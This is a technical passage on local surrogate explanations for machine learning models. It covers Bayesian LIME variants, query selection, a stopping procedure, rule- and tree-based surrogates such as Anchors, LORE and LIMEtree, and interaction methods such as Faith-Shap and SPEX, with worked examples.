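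Slack and colleagues tested the forecast on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, and the intervals were close to the requested widths. The forecasts ranged from 200 to 5,000 queries per image at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones, so no fixed number would have suited every image.

Slack and colleagues also checked how often 95 per cent intervals from 100 queries contained the scores from 10,000 queries. The proportion ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 per cent across two tabular datasets, four classes of photographs and seven digits. With a Bayesian version of KernelSHAP, it ranged from 87.9 to 98.4 per cent. These results depend on weak assumptions about σ². With strong assumptions, the proportion fell as low as 72 per cent in one setting and rose to 100 per cent in others, where the intervals were wider than necessary.

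This test compared the intervals with the method's own answer from more queries, so the intervals cover only sampling noise. In the earlier example, where the model needs two columns to be in the instance's bins, BayesLIME's interval would narrow around LIME's misleading score of 0.25.

BayesLIME also estimates the size of the surrogate's error, which would reveal the poor fit in this example. This estimate covers only the inputs that BayesLIME draws, so it can't detect a neighbourhood of the wrong size or an unsuitable reference value. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may still fail on a highly curved model.

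### BayLIME: trading noise for a prior's mistakes

The similarly named BayLIME, from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, uses Bayesian regression for a different purpose. It starts from an informed guess about the scores, called a prior, and combines it with the results of the queries. For a single feature and equal weights w, the final score is

λ/(λ + αwn) · prior score + αwn/(λ + αwn) · score from the queries

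In this formula, λ is the confidence in the prior, and α is the precision of the surrogate's fit, not the error rate used earlier. The prior counts for as much as λ/(αw) queries.

Suppose the prior counts as much as 200 queries and the designer makes 100. The prior then gets two thirds of the weight, so the noise between runs falls to a third of what it would be without the prior. If the prior score is 0.60 and LIME's target quantity is 0.30, the final scores cluster around 0.50. They are much more stable than LIME's but wrong by 0.20. Reducing the prior's weight to 5 per cent would take 3,800 queries.

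A slightly wrong prior can still be worth using. In this example, BayLIME has a lower mean squared error than an estimate from the queries alone if the prior's error is less than about 1.4 times the standard deviation of LIME's scores between runs. That standard deviation shrinks as the number of queries grows, so a rough prior that helps with few queries can do more harm than good with many.

Zhao and colleagues obtained priors from the explanations of similar instances, from other explanation methods, and from tools that check models for faults. In 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, informed priors made the ranking of features more consistent than LIME's, especially with few queries. Without an informed prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME. Averaging in the explanations of similar instances makes neighbouring explanations more alike regardless of how the model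 behaves, so it would inflate the results of any test of stability between neighbours.

Consistency couldn't show that the priors were right, so Zhao and colleagues also tested image classifiers with a planted backdoor, a small pattern that makes the model misclassify any image containing it. They scored how well each explanation's highlighted area matched the pattern, from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.385 and 0.599 on two kinds of backdoor, and BayLIME scored 0.406 and 0.637. The priors came from a backdoor detector that scored only 0.000 and 0.150 by itself. In the one published example with a score of zero, the detector had marked a spot just beside the pattern, which may explain why its priors still helped a little.

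Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but they argue that discarding evidence without good reason is also a mistake. A prior pulls the scores towards what people already expected, so someone looking for unexpected behaviour in a model has particular reason to be cautious. Reporting the prior's weight and the scores without it would let the reader see how much the prior changed the scores.

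### Choosing informative queries

Some queries reduce the noise more than others. If LIME has always removed two image segments together, the surrogate can't separate their effects, so an image that removes only one of them is much more informative than another that removes both.

BayesLIME uses this idea in a method Slack and colleagues call focused sampling. It generates a pool of masks, estimates how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each, and queries the model mostly on those with uncertain predictions. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling needed 300 queries to come within a set distance of the explanation produced with 10,000 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450.

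Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that focused sampling ignores how far a candidate is from the instance. Their method, EAGLE, picks the candidates with the highest value of

π(z) · zᵀVz

where V is the surrogate's covariance matrix, apart from a scale factor. The second part is large when z would help to separate scores that are still uncertain, and the weight π(z) favours inputs near the instance. Chugh and colleagues prove that, for a linear surrogate, this rule picks the query that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the scores the most.

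EAGLE was compared with eight other methods on 50 instances from each of six datasets, with up to 500 queries per explanation. The table shows the average Jaccard index of the top five features between repeated runs.

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | Best of the other six | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.834 (Tilia) | 0.802 |
| German credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.721 (Tilia) | 0.775 |
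| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.783 (Tilia) | 0.822 |
| Gamma telescope | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.648 (BayLIME) | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.749 (US-LIME) | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.920 (GLIME) | 0.825 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on four datasets. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree, was more stable on COMPAS, as was GLIME on ImageNet. DLIME's scores of 0.12 to 0.41 on the tabular datasets are hard to explain, because it should return the same features every time. The experiment may have run DLIME differently, so its comparisons with the older methods warrant some caution.

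Chugh and colleagues also counted how many queries EAGLE needed to match BayesLIME with 500 queries. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 (22 to 38 per cent fewer) when they measured the surrogate's remaining uncertainty. It needed 60 to 240 (52 to 88 per cent fewer) on a combined measure of how consistent signs and ranks were between runs. The first measure favours EAGLE because it is close to what EAGLE's rule maximises.

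Choosing which queries to make also takes time. On COMPAS, 500 queries took LIME 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2 and BayesLIME 14.6. LIME could make about 36,000 queries in the time EAGLE took to make 500. Even if EAGLE's 500 queries were as good as 1,000 random ones, EAGLE would save time only if each query took longer than about 16 milliseconds. Most models for tabular data answer faster than that, but a large neural network or a paid online service may take longer.

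Much of this work seems avoidable. The matrix V depends on the masks and their weights, not on the model's outputs, so EAGLE could choose all its queries before making the first one. If the weights depend only on the masks, someone explaining many images with 20 segments each could use the same list of masks for all of them.

### Planning all the queries in advance

Statisticians call this kind of planning optimal experimental design. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, applied it to the version of LIME for tabular data that doesn't bin features. They searched for the set of inputs that minimizes the scores' joint uncertainty, measured by the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix. The solution is usually a handful of points around the instance. Querying a fixed model twice at the same point gives no new information, so they added a little random noise to spread the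 queries around each point. They also queried the instance itself.

The test used a curve with a single feature, 11 instances, ten queries per explanation and 100 runs. The planned design had a lower weighted squared error than LIME at 10 of the 11 instances, with improvements ranging from almost nothing to 21 per cent. At the remaining instance, on the edge of the data, its error was 35 per cent higher.

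The paper also reports the correlation between the surrogate and the curve. With one feature, only the sign of the slope can change this correlation. At one instance it averaged 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for the planned design, which suggests that LIME's slope had the wrong sign in about 30 of the 100 runs. The squared errors there, 34,171 and 34,165, barely differ, even though a wrong sign is a serious mistake.

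Stadler and colleagues assume that the designer already knows a good kernel width. They found theirs with OptiLIME, which runs LIME many times, so the whole procedure didn't save queries. They also haven't tested the method on several features or with feature selection.

Choosing queries for how informative they are can also change what the scores measure. In the earlier x³ example, Gaussian noise gave a slope of 3.75, but querying only one standard deviation to either side, at 0.5 and 1.5, gives 3.25. For a linear model, both methods would give the same slope. The guarantees for EAGLE and Green LIME assume that the surrogate matches the model's shape, or nearly does. Slack and colleagues checked for this problem on ImageNet and found that, after about 1,000 queries, focused sampling gave practically the same scores as random sampling with 10,000. A designer can make the same check on a few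 instances before using a selection rule on the rest.

When queries take little compute, making more random ones is simpler than using a rule to select them. If most of the random queries get almost no weight, drawing nearby inputs more often, as GLIME does, avoids wasting queries and still needs no selection rule.

### A stopping procedure

The following procedure combines S-LIME's forecast with Goldwasser and Hooker's use of new data. It estimates the noise from separate batches, so it doesn't depend on BayesLIME's assumptions about the surrogate's errors.

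1. Decide what the explanation has to establish, for example which five features matter most, or one score to within ±0.02. Set the error rate and the maximum number of queries.
2. Make 5,000 queries in ten independent batches of 500, using larger batches if there are many features or the kernel is narrow. Fix the list of features, fit a surrogate to each batch, and record the average and standard deviation of every score and of every gap that matters.
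3. Calculate how many queries the final sample needs. If this exceeds the maximum, stop and report the features as tied.
4. Otherwise, draw a new sample of that size in ten batches and test once, without the data from step 2.
5. If the test fails, report a tie. Don't keep adding queries until it passes.

Suppose the fifth and sixth features differ by 0.010 on average in step 2, with a standard deviation of 0.020 between batches. The standard error of the average gap is 0.020/√10 = 0.0063, so the gap is 1.58 standard errors. A 95 per cent test with ten batches requires 2.26 standard errors. Aiming for 3.16 gives about an 80 per cent chance of passing if the gap is real, so the final sample needs 5,000 × (3.16/1.58)² = 20,000 queries.

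A designer can claim that five features rank above all the rest only if each of the five passes the test against every feature outside the group. If the designer instead wants to report whichever comparisons pass, they have to divide the error rate among the comparisons, as the adjusted version of S-LIME does.

The explanation should include the interval for each score, any ties, the number of queries, and whether the procedure reached its maximum. It should also give the settings that determine the target quantity, such as the kernel width and reference values, and any prior or query-selection rule. Patel found that with 120 instances, even small systematic differences were statistically significant, which is a reason to report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

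For a refused loan, the result might read: "Missed payments raised the predicted risk by 0.21 ± 0.01 and low income by 0.12 ± 0.01. Savings and length of employment are tied for third after 20,000 queries. These ranges cover random variation in the method, not errors in its design."

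## Replacing the linear surrogate with rules or trees

More queries can't rescue a linear surrogate if the target model is far from linear in the mask. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise:

| Mask | Output of the model | Best linear fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

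With equal weights, the average output is 0.5 whether a feature is present or absent. Both coefficients and R² are therefore 0, although removing either feature from the full input changes the output. KernelSHAP would also give both features a score of 0, because each raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second.

Distance weights help a little. If each missing feature halves the weight, both coefficients become −0.33, which has the right sign for an instance with both features. R² rises to 0.20. But the surrogate predicts 0.89 for an input with neither feature, for which the model returns 0.

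A decision tree, by contrast, can reproduce the model exactly with four leaves, by splitting on one feature and then on the other within each branch. But most tree-fitting software can miss this tree because it is greedy, meaning it picks whichever split reduces the error most at that step. Here no first split reduces the error, since each half would still contain one 0 and one 1. A learner that requires some improvement stops with a single leaf that predicts 0.5. One that splits anyway has to choose between tied features, and if eight irrelevant features are also in the mask, it starts with an irrelevant one about 80 per cent of the time.

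Distance weights break this tie too, because with them a split on either feature removes 10 per cent of the error. With only a few features, the designer can also query every mask and grow the tree to full depth.

### Detecting a linear failure

For images and text, each mask gives a single input. A deterministic target model therefore has one fixed output per mask, so a low R² means that the surrogate has the wrong form. For tables, R² can also be low because the model's outputs vary within a bin.

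Residuals help separate the two causes. The designer sorts the altered inputs into four groups by whether each of two features is present, and averages the residuals in each group. In the example above, the averages are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If the linear surrogate had the right form, all four would be close to zero. This test takes no extra queries. However, 20 segments form 190 pairs, and a few will look unusual by chance, so the designer should check those on fresh inputs. This test also misses effects that appear only when three or more features change together.

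If the surrogate uses raw values, the designer can plot the residuals against each column. A U shape suggests a curved relationship, and a sudden jump suggests a threshold.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces LIME's scores with a single rule. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the instance, that keeps the model's prediction the same with high probability. For the review "This movie is not bad", which their model rates as positive, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". LIME gave "not" a positive score for this review, and a reader might wrongly expect the word to have the same effect elsewhere.

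Two numbers describe a rule A. Both depend on D, the perturbation distribution:

precision(A) = probability that an altered input gets the instance's class, given that A holds

coverage(A) = probability that A holds for an altered input

The aim is to find the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95.

Take the spam filter from the earlier example, and suppose it blocks any message with a spam probability above 0.5. If each word of "free prize" stays with probability 1/2, the possible rules are:

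| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.5 | 1 |
| "free" is present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "prize" is present | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are present | 1 | 0.25 |

The anchor is "prize". LIME gave "free" a score of 0.24, but the anchor omits it because "free" never moves the spam probability across 0.5. An anchor describes only the predicted class, so it can't show that deleting "free" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60.

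Real instances have far too many possible rules to test them all, so the method builds them up step by step:

1. It forms every rule with one condition.
2. It estimates each rule's precision by drawing altered inputs that satisfy the rule and checking whether the model's prediction stays the same. A bandit algorithm, which decides where the next query is most useful, concentrates on the rules whose ranking is still in doubt.
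3. It keeps the ten rules with the highest precision, to within a tolerance of 0.1.
4. If it is confident that one of them has a precision above 0.95, it records that rule as an anchor, provided that its coverage beats the best anchor so far.
5. It adds one more condition to each of the ten rules, drops any whose coverage is already too low, and goes back to step 2.

The number of queries needed depends on how close a rule's precision is to the threshold. An ordinary binomial test needs 59 queries to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a rule that never fails has a precision above 0.95. It needs about 1,000 for a rule with a true precision of 0.96. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

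This search handles the model that needs exactly one of two features better than a greedy tree does. Neither condition is useful alone, but the search still tries pairs, and the right pair has a precision of 1. With 20 features, though, all 20 single conditions have a precision of 0.5, and if the method keeps ten of them at random, it loses both useful ones 24 per cent of the time. It would then probably produce a longer rule than necessary.

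### How well people use anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users who applied each explanation to unseen instances, with three tabular datasets and three kinds of model. The simulated users predicted correctly 93 to 100 per cent of the time when an anchor applied, and 66 to 81 per cent of the time when they applied LIME's explanations to every instance. In a second version, they used LIME only when its surrogate's confidence passed a cut-off, which was tuned on the test data to match the anchors' precision. LIME then covered more instances in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and anchors covered more in the other four. Real users couldn't tune such a cut-off, but the result suggests that the main advantage of anchors is that a user knows when an anchor applies.

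In one study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course predicted what a model would do, with the option to answer "I don't know". The table shows how often their predictions were right and, in brackets, how often they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% (80%) | 68% (89%) | 100% (43%) |
| Reoffending | 83% (64%) | 98% (55%) | 98% (25%) |
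| Questions about an image | 62% (40%) | 58% (72%) | 93% (32%) |
| Questions about another image | 68% (31%) | 76% (54%) | 99% (27%) |

Students with an anchor were usually right when they answered, but they often declined to. On the income task, LIME users got roughly 61 per cent of all instances right and 28 per cent wrong, compared with 43 per cent right and none wrong for anchor users. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. Anchor users were also faster, at 13 seconds per prediction against 28.5. After a second explanation, LIME users were slightly more precise on this task, at 90 per cent against 87.

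### When anchors are too long or too short

Predictions near the decision boundary need long rules. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom the model gives a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000. His anchor has nine conditions, in a dataset with 12 columns, and would apply to hardly anyone else. They suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

The Alan Turing Institute warns that Anchors may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict, even though a search can in principle always fall back on a rule that fixes every feature. Binning, which the method needs for continuous features, could cause this. In the earlier example, the $30,000 threshold falls inside a bin from $25,000 to $45,000. If incomes are spread evenly, the model refuses a quarter of the people in that bin, so for an applicant earning $40,000, even a rule that fixes every feature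 has a precision of at most 0.75.

Very short rules can also be uninformative. If the model gives 96 per cent of altered inputs the same class, almost any condition passes the test. But a short rule may expose a fault in the model. When a question-answering model was shown a picture of a dog, the anchor for "What animal is featured in this picture?" was just the word "What". The model also answered "dog" when asked what toenail was paired in the flowchart.

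### LORE: rules with suggested changes

An anchor tells a refused applicant what is enough for a refusal, but not what would change it. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, get both from one decision tree. Their method, LORE, generates 1,000 inputs near the instance, half with the instance's class and half with the other class. It starts with copies of the instance and runs ten rounds of a genetic algorithm, which mixes columns between inputs, changes some values at random and keeps the fittest. For the half with the instance's class, the fitness of an altered input z is

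1[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − 1[z = x]

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. The formula rewards inputs close to the instance x but not identical to it. For the other half, the first term rewards a different class instead.

LORE then fits a decision tree to the 1,000 inputs and the model's classes. In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan. Following this applicant down the tree gives the rule

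age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 → deny

To suggest changes, LORE looks at every leaf where the tree grants the loan and counts the conditions the applicant fails for each. Of the four such leaves, two require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different type of job. The other two require two changes, so LORE leaves them out. It doesn't consider whether a change is possible, though Guidotti and colleagues say the count could be extended to do so.

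The main experiment compared LORE with LIME on random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, using three datasets. It measured how often each surrogate gave the instance the same class as the model. LORE did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time and LIME 82 to 100 per cent. LORE scored higher in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was largest for the random forest on COMPAS data (94 per cent against 83), while LIME did much better for the neural network on income data (100 per cent against 92). This is an easy test, since the surrogate has to get only one class right per explanation. LORE's tree also matched the model on 99 per cent of the generated inputs, but LORE had fitted the tree to those same inputs.

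The suggested changes were much less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues made the smallest change that satisfied a suggestion, the model's prediction matched the tree's only 59 per cent of the time. An applicant who followed the advice would often get the same refusal. These changes fall just past the tree's threshold, where a slight error in the threshold matters most. Four simpler ways of generating the inputs did worse, at 35 to 50 per cent. A designer can avoid giving false advice by querying the model once for each suggestion and discarding those that fail.

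LORE needs up to about 10,000 queries, twice LIME's default for tables. It also introduces new values one column at a time, so it can generate the same impossible records as LIME.

### LIMEtree: one tree for several classes

LIME fits a separate surrogate to each class, so for a photograph that might show a tabby or a tiger cat, it gives two separate lists of scores. *LIMEtree* instead fits one regression tree in which every leaf predicts the probabilities of all the chosen classes. The tree grows until its weighted squared error, summed over the classes, falls below a limit the user sets.

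A small tree has to put several masks in one leaf and predict the average of their outputs. Suppose a tree for the spam filter splits only on "prize". The leaf where "prize" is present covers "free prize" (0.90) and "prize" (0.60), so it predicts 0.75. The other leaf covers "free" (0.30) and the empty message (0.18), so it predicts 0.24. Neither prediction matches the filter's output for any of the four messages.

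One version of LIMEtree corrects this. For each leaf, it finds the mask that removes the fewest features, queries the model on that mask, and replaces the leaf's average with the result. The two leaves now predict 0.90 and 0.30, so the statement "deleting 'prize' lowers the spam probability from 0.90 to 0.30" is exactly right. However, the predictions for the other two messages get worse, and with equal weights the average squared error doubles.

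A tree can match the model on every mask only if each mask has its own leaf. With d features, that takes 2^d leaves, and therefore 1,024 model queries for 10 image segments and over a million for 20. This works for images and text but not for tables, where many different rows share a mask.

In tests on several image and tabular datasets, the basic version matched the top three classes more closely than LIME at two thirds of LIME's complexity. The version with corrected leaves needed three quarters of LIME's complexity to do so on images, and it did worse than LIME on tables even at full depth. These fractions understate the size of the trees, because the paper measures complexity as a tree's depth, or LIME's number of coefficients, divided by the number of features. With 12 segments, LIME has 12 coefficients for each class, while a tree at two thirds of that complexity has a depth of 8 and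 up to 256 leaves.

A pilot study with eight people suggests that the trees are useful but hard to read. Participants saw images containing three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and said how one object's presence affected the model's confidence in another. They answered 25 per cent more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME. All of them rated LIME easy to use and LIMEtree difficult, which suggests that some had misread LIME's scores without noticing. Software could extract the relevant branch for the user, but the study didn't test that.

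### Neural decision trees

An ordinary tree predicts the same value everywhere within a leaf, so it approximates a slope with steps. When many features matter, it needs many leaves to do this accurately. For a model that adds up ten independent, evenly spread features of equal importance, a linear surrogate is exact, while a tree with 16 leaves that splits each of four features in half explains only 30 per cent of the variation.

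Bouyahia and Kalogeratos smooth out the steps in a tree's predictions by making its splits gradual. They fit an ordinary tree to LIME's altered inputs and convert it into an equivalent neural network with one unit for each split. A hard split returns −1 or +1 depending on which side of the threshold an input falls. They replace this output with tanh(γu), where u is the distance past the threshold and γ sets how sharp the split is. Gradient descent then adjusts all the splits and leaf values together to reduce LIME's weighted squared error.

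The target model was a neural network with four hidden layers. The baselines were LIME with a linear surrogate and LIME with an ordinary tree.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
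| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had a higher R² than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets, averaging 0.75 against 0.60. Its R² was lower than the linear surrogate's on Ames housing, which has 80 columns. Compared with ten other LIME variants, it had the best R² on six datasets, a lower R² than GLIME on breast cancer, and the lowest of all on Ames housing. The comparison didn't include LORE or LIMEtree, the obvious alternatives. The definition of R² also doesn't require held-out inputs, so some of the more flexible surrogate's lead may be due to overfitting.

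Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that lower stability reflects the neural tree's greater expressive power and can even help uncover better explanations. This is a generous reading of the digits result, because a user who sees only one run cannot tell which of the differing explanations is better.

In another experiment, they made the target model deeper and found that with three or more hidden layers, the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2, while the neural tree's fell much less. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the model has four hidden layers and the linear R² never falls below 0.24.

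The smoothing also makes the tree harder to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used γ = 1, so an input half a unit past a threshold gives 0.46 instead of 1. Several leaves then contribute to the prediction, and a rule taken from a single path only approximates the surrogate. Their theory treats the surrogate's gradient as the explanation, which gives the user a list of scores again. The method also works by refining the splits of a greedy tree, so it has nothing to refine if that tree stopped at its root.

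### Curved surrogates

Other variants fit a nonlinear function instead of dividing the space into boxes. According to the survey by Knab and colleagues, QLIME fits a quadratic model. BMB-LIME fits adaptive regression splines, which join straight pieces at points chosen from the data, and averages over resampled data to make the result more stable.

Splines suit models with a few bends. In the earlier bank example, income stops mattering above 3, and a spline with one join at 3 would fit that exactly. Quadratic surrogates suit smooth curves, but only when the inputs are raw feature values. Squaring the 0s and 1s of a binary mask changes nothing, so the quadratic adds only products of different features. With either surrogate, a feature no longer has one score that holds across the neighbourhood, so the explanation has to give the slope at the instance or show the curve.

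### What rules and trees cost

A rule that is short and precise usually applies to few cases. *Anchors* reports an average coverage of 4.8 per cent for a boosted-tree model of reoffending. Picking ten anchors that overlap as little as possible raised total coverage to about 50 per cent. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) points out that each extra rule has to cover a narrower slice of cases, and that the list becomes harder to interpret as it grows.

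Rules can also change from run to run. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times per instance and compared which features the rules used. For neural networks and support vector machines, LORE's average Jaccard index ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 and Anchors' from 0.32 to 0.79. These figures understate the variation because the comparison treats two rules with the same features but different thresholds as identical. A slight change in the sample can swap two nearly tied splits at the top of a tree, which changes every rule below them.

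Changing the surrogate also leaves the sampling problem unsolved. Suppose the rule "income above $50,000" guarantees a loan unless the applicant has heavy debts. If 4 per cent of the altered applicants have heavy debts, the rule's precision is 0.96 and it qualifies as an anchor. But if 20 per cent of self-employed applicants have heavy debts, the rule would be right only 80 per cent of the time for them. For tables, Anchors fixes the columns in the rule and copies the rest from a randomly chosen real row. The copied columns are therefore consistent with one another, but they may be inconsistent with the fixed ones.

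### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice of surrogate as a trade-off between three properties: how complex it is, how closely it matches the target model, and how large a region it covers. Improving one usually worsens another. The paper measures coverage as the radius of a sphere around the instance, whereas *Anchors* measures it as the probability that a rule applies.

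They trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents and fitted logistic regressions to 2,000 points drawn from spheres of different sizes. As the sphere shrank, the regressions matched the network better, and the coefficient of one feature changed from positive to negative. On another toy dataset, decision trees with no depth limit fit well at every radius, but larger spheres needed more complicated trees. When the depth was capped at 4 or at 1, fidelity fell as the sphere grew.

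LORE's experiments show the same pattern on real data. For COMPAS, a single tree for the whole test set had a depth of 12 and matched the model's class for 90 per cent of instances. LORE's local trees had an average depth of 4.7 and matched it for 94 per cent.

Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend holding fixed the properties the user cares about most and exploring the rest over a range of radii. They refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, each time on 200 fresh points, to show how much the coefficients varied. If two surrogates are equally simple and equally accurate, they would choose the one that covers more, because it tells the user about more cases. Almost all the evidence comes from data with two features. With dozens of features, a sphere contains so many directions that 2,000 points may be too few to judge the fit.

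### Choosing a surrogate

A linear surrogate is the sensible place to start, since it is quick to fit and usually the most stable. The designer should measure R² on fresh inputs and check the residuals before replacing it. After that, the choice depends on what the residuals look like and what the user wants to know:

| Situation | Surrogate | What to give the user with it |
|---|---|---|
| High R² on fresh inputs and no pattern in the residuals | Linear | R² and the size of the neighbourhood |
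| Residuals curve or bend with one column's value | Quadratic or spline | The curve, or the slope at the instance |
| The user wants to know when the same decision would apply | Anchor | Precision, coverage and how the method altered the inputs |
| The user wants a different decision | LORE | Only the suggested changes that the model confirms |
| Several classes compete and there are about ten segments or words | LIMEtree with a leaf for every mask | The branches that answer the user's question |
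| Close agreement with the model matters more than readable rules | Neural decision tree | The average and spread over several runs |

The reader's ability to follow an explanation, not the fitting software, should determine its maximum size. A designer who decides that an applicant can follow three conditions should fit a tree of depth 3, measure its R² on fresh inputs, and compare it with a linear surrogate limited to three features. If neither fits, the designer can shrink the neighbourhood until one does, and report its final size. When an applicant's anchor needs nine conditions, it may be more useful to say that the decision was close and list the single changes that would have reversed it.

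## Adding interactions and explaining language models

When features act together, a designer can keep the regression's linear terms and add terms, called interactions, for groups of features, instead of replacing the regression with rules or a tree.

Take a sentiment model that gives a text 0 if it contains neither "not" nor "bad", 0 for "not" alone, −1 for "bad" alone and +0.5 for "not bad". With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is missing, this formula reproduces all four outputs:

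score = 0 × not − 1 × bad + 1.5 × not × bad

The interaction is the part of the joint output that the separate words don't account for, which here is 0.5 − 0 − (−1) = 1.5. Larger groups work the same way, so the term for three words is the output for all three minus the constant and the terms for the single words and pairs.

A linear surrogate that weights the four texts equally gives "not" a score of 0.75 and "bad" a score of −0.25, and KernelSHAP gives the same scores. The surrogate's R² is only 0.53, and it predicts 0.125 for "not bad" instead of 0.5. A reader might also take "not" for a word of praise, although it has no effect by itself.

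The exact formula can mislead too, because its single-word terms describe what each word does in an otherwise empty text. Starting from "not bad" and deleting words gives different terms:

| | "not" | "bad" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding words to an empty text | 0 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Deleting words from "not bad" | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Linear fit (effect of adding) | +0.75 | −0.25 | – |

Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score by 0.5, which a reader couldn't tell from the −1 in the first row. The linear fit averages a word's effects with and without the other word. For example, "not" adds 0 to an empty text and 1.5 to "bad", so its weight is 0.75. An explanation with interactions has to include the text it starts from, because a word's effect depends on the other words.

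### Why the terms need to be sparse

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 triples and about 79 million groups of up to five words. Ordinary least squares needs at least one query per term, so fitting them all is infeasible. If any group might matter, a small sample of queries is not enough, because the model's output could depend on one particular set of five words that the sample never isolates.

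Assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few groups have sizeable effects, reduces the task to finding those groups. This can take far fewer queries than measuring every group.

### Faith-Shap

*Faith-Shap* (2022) extends KernelSHAP's regression to groups of up to ℓ features. It picks the scores E(T) that minimise

Σ over S of μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ E(T) ]²

where the inner sum covers every group T of at most ℓ features inside S. As before, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The weights μ(S) are KernelSHAP's, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on the full input and the empty one. With ℓ = 1, the scores are ordinary Shapley values. *Faith-Shap* proves that, among scores that come from a weighted fit of this kind, only these satisfy the group versions of the four Shapley properties.

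For "not bad", ℓ = 2 returns the exact terms 0, −1 and 1.5. If the model uses groups of more than ℓ words, the fit assigns their effects to smaller groups. Suppose a model returns 1 only when three particular words are all present. With ℓ = 2, each pair scores 1/2 and each single word scores −1/6. No word lowers this model's output, so the negative scores come entirely from the limit on group size. A designer can check for this by raising ℓ by one and seeing whether the smaller groups' scores change.

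This check soon requires too much computation, because the regression still includes a term for every group of features up to the size limit. In the *SPEX* experiments (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), regressions with groups of up to four features were practical only for texts of 8 to 15 words, and regressions with pairs only for texts of up to 63 words.

### How SPEX finds interactions

Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods without interactions give "never" and "fails" positive scores separately. Their method, SPEX, looks for the important groups without listing them all. It writes the model's output as

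f(m) = Σ over k of F(k) · (−1)^(number of features in both k and m)

Here m is the set of features present and k is a group. This is a Fourier transform for masks. The "not bad" model has coefficients of −0.375 for "not", 0.125 for "bad" and 0.375 for the pair, plus a constant. Each squared coefficient is the amount that group contributes to the output's variance across all masks. The pair accounts for 47 per cent of the variance, which is the part that the linear surrogate, with its R² of 0.53, left unexplained. Small errors in the outputs stay small in these coefficients. In the earlier expansion, the term for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors build up.

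SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. It queries the model on a structured batch of masks, usually 256. Transforming the outputs gives 256 sums, each of which mixes many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large one.
2. It repeats the batch with a fixed set of features flipped in every mask, so that present features become absent and the reverse. Flipping "not" reverses the sign of the coefficients for "not" and "not bad" but leaves the one for "bad" alone. The pattern of signs over many such flips therefore identifies the group. SPEX takes the flips from an error-correcting code, so it can still read the pattern when small coefficients blur it.
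3. It subtracts each coefficient it identifies from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient on its own, and the search continues until it finds nothing new.

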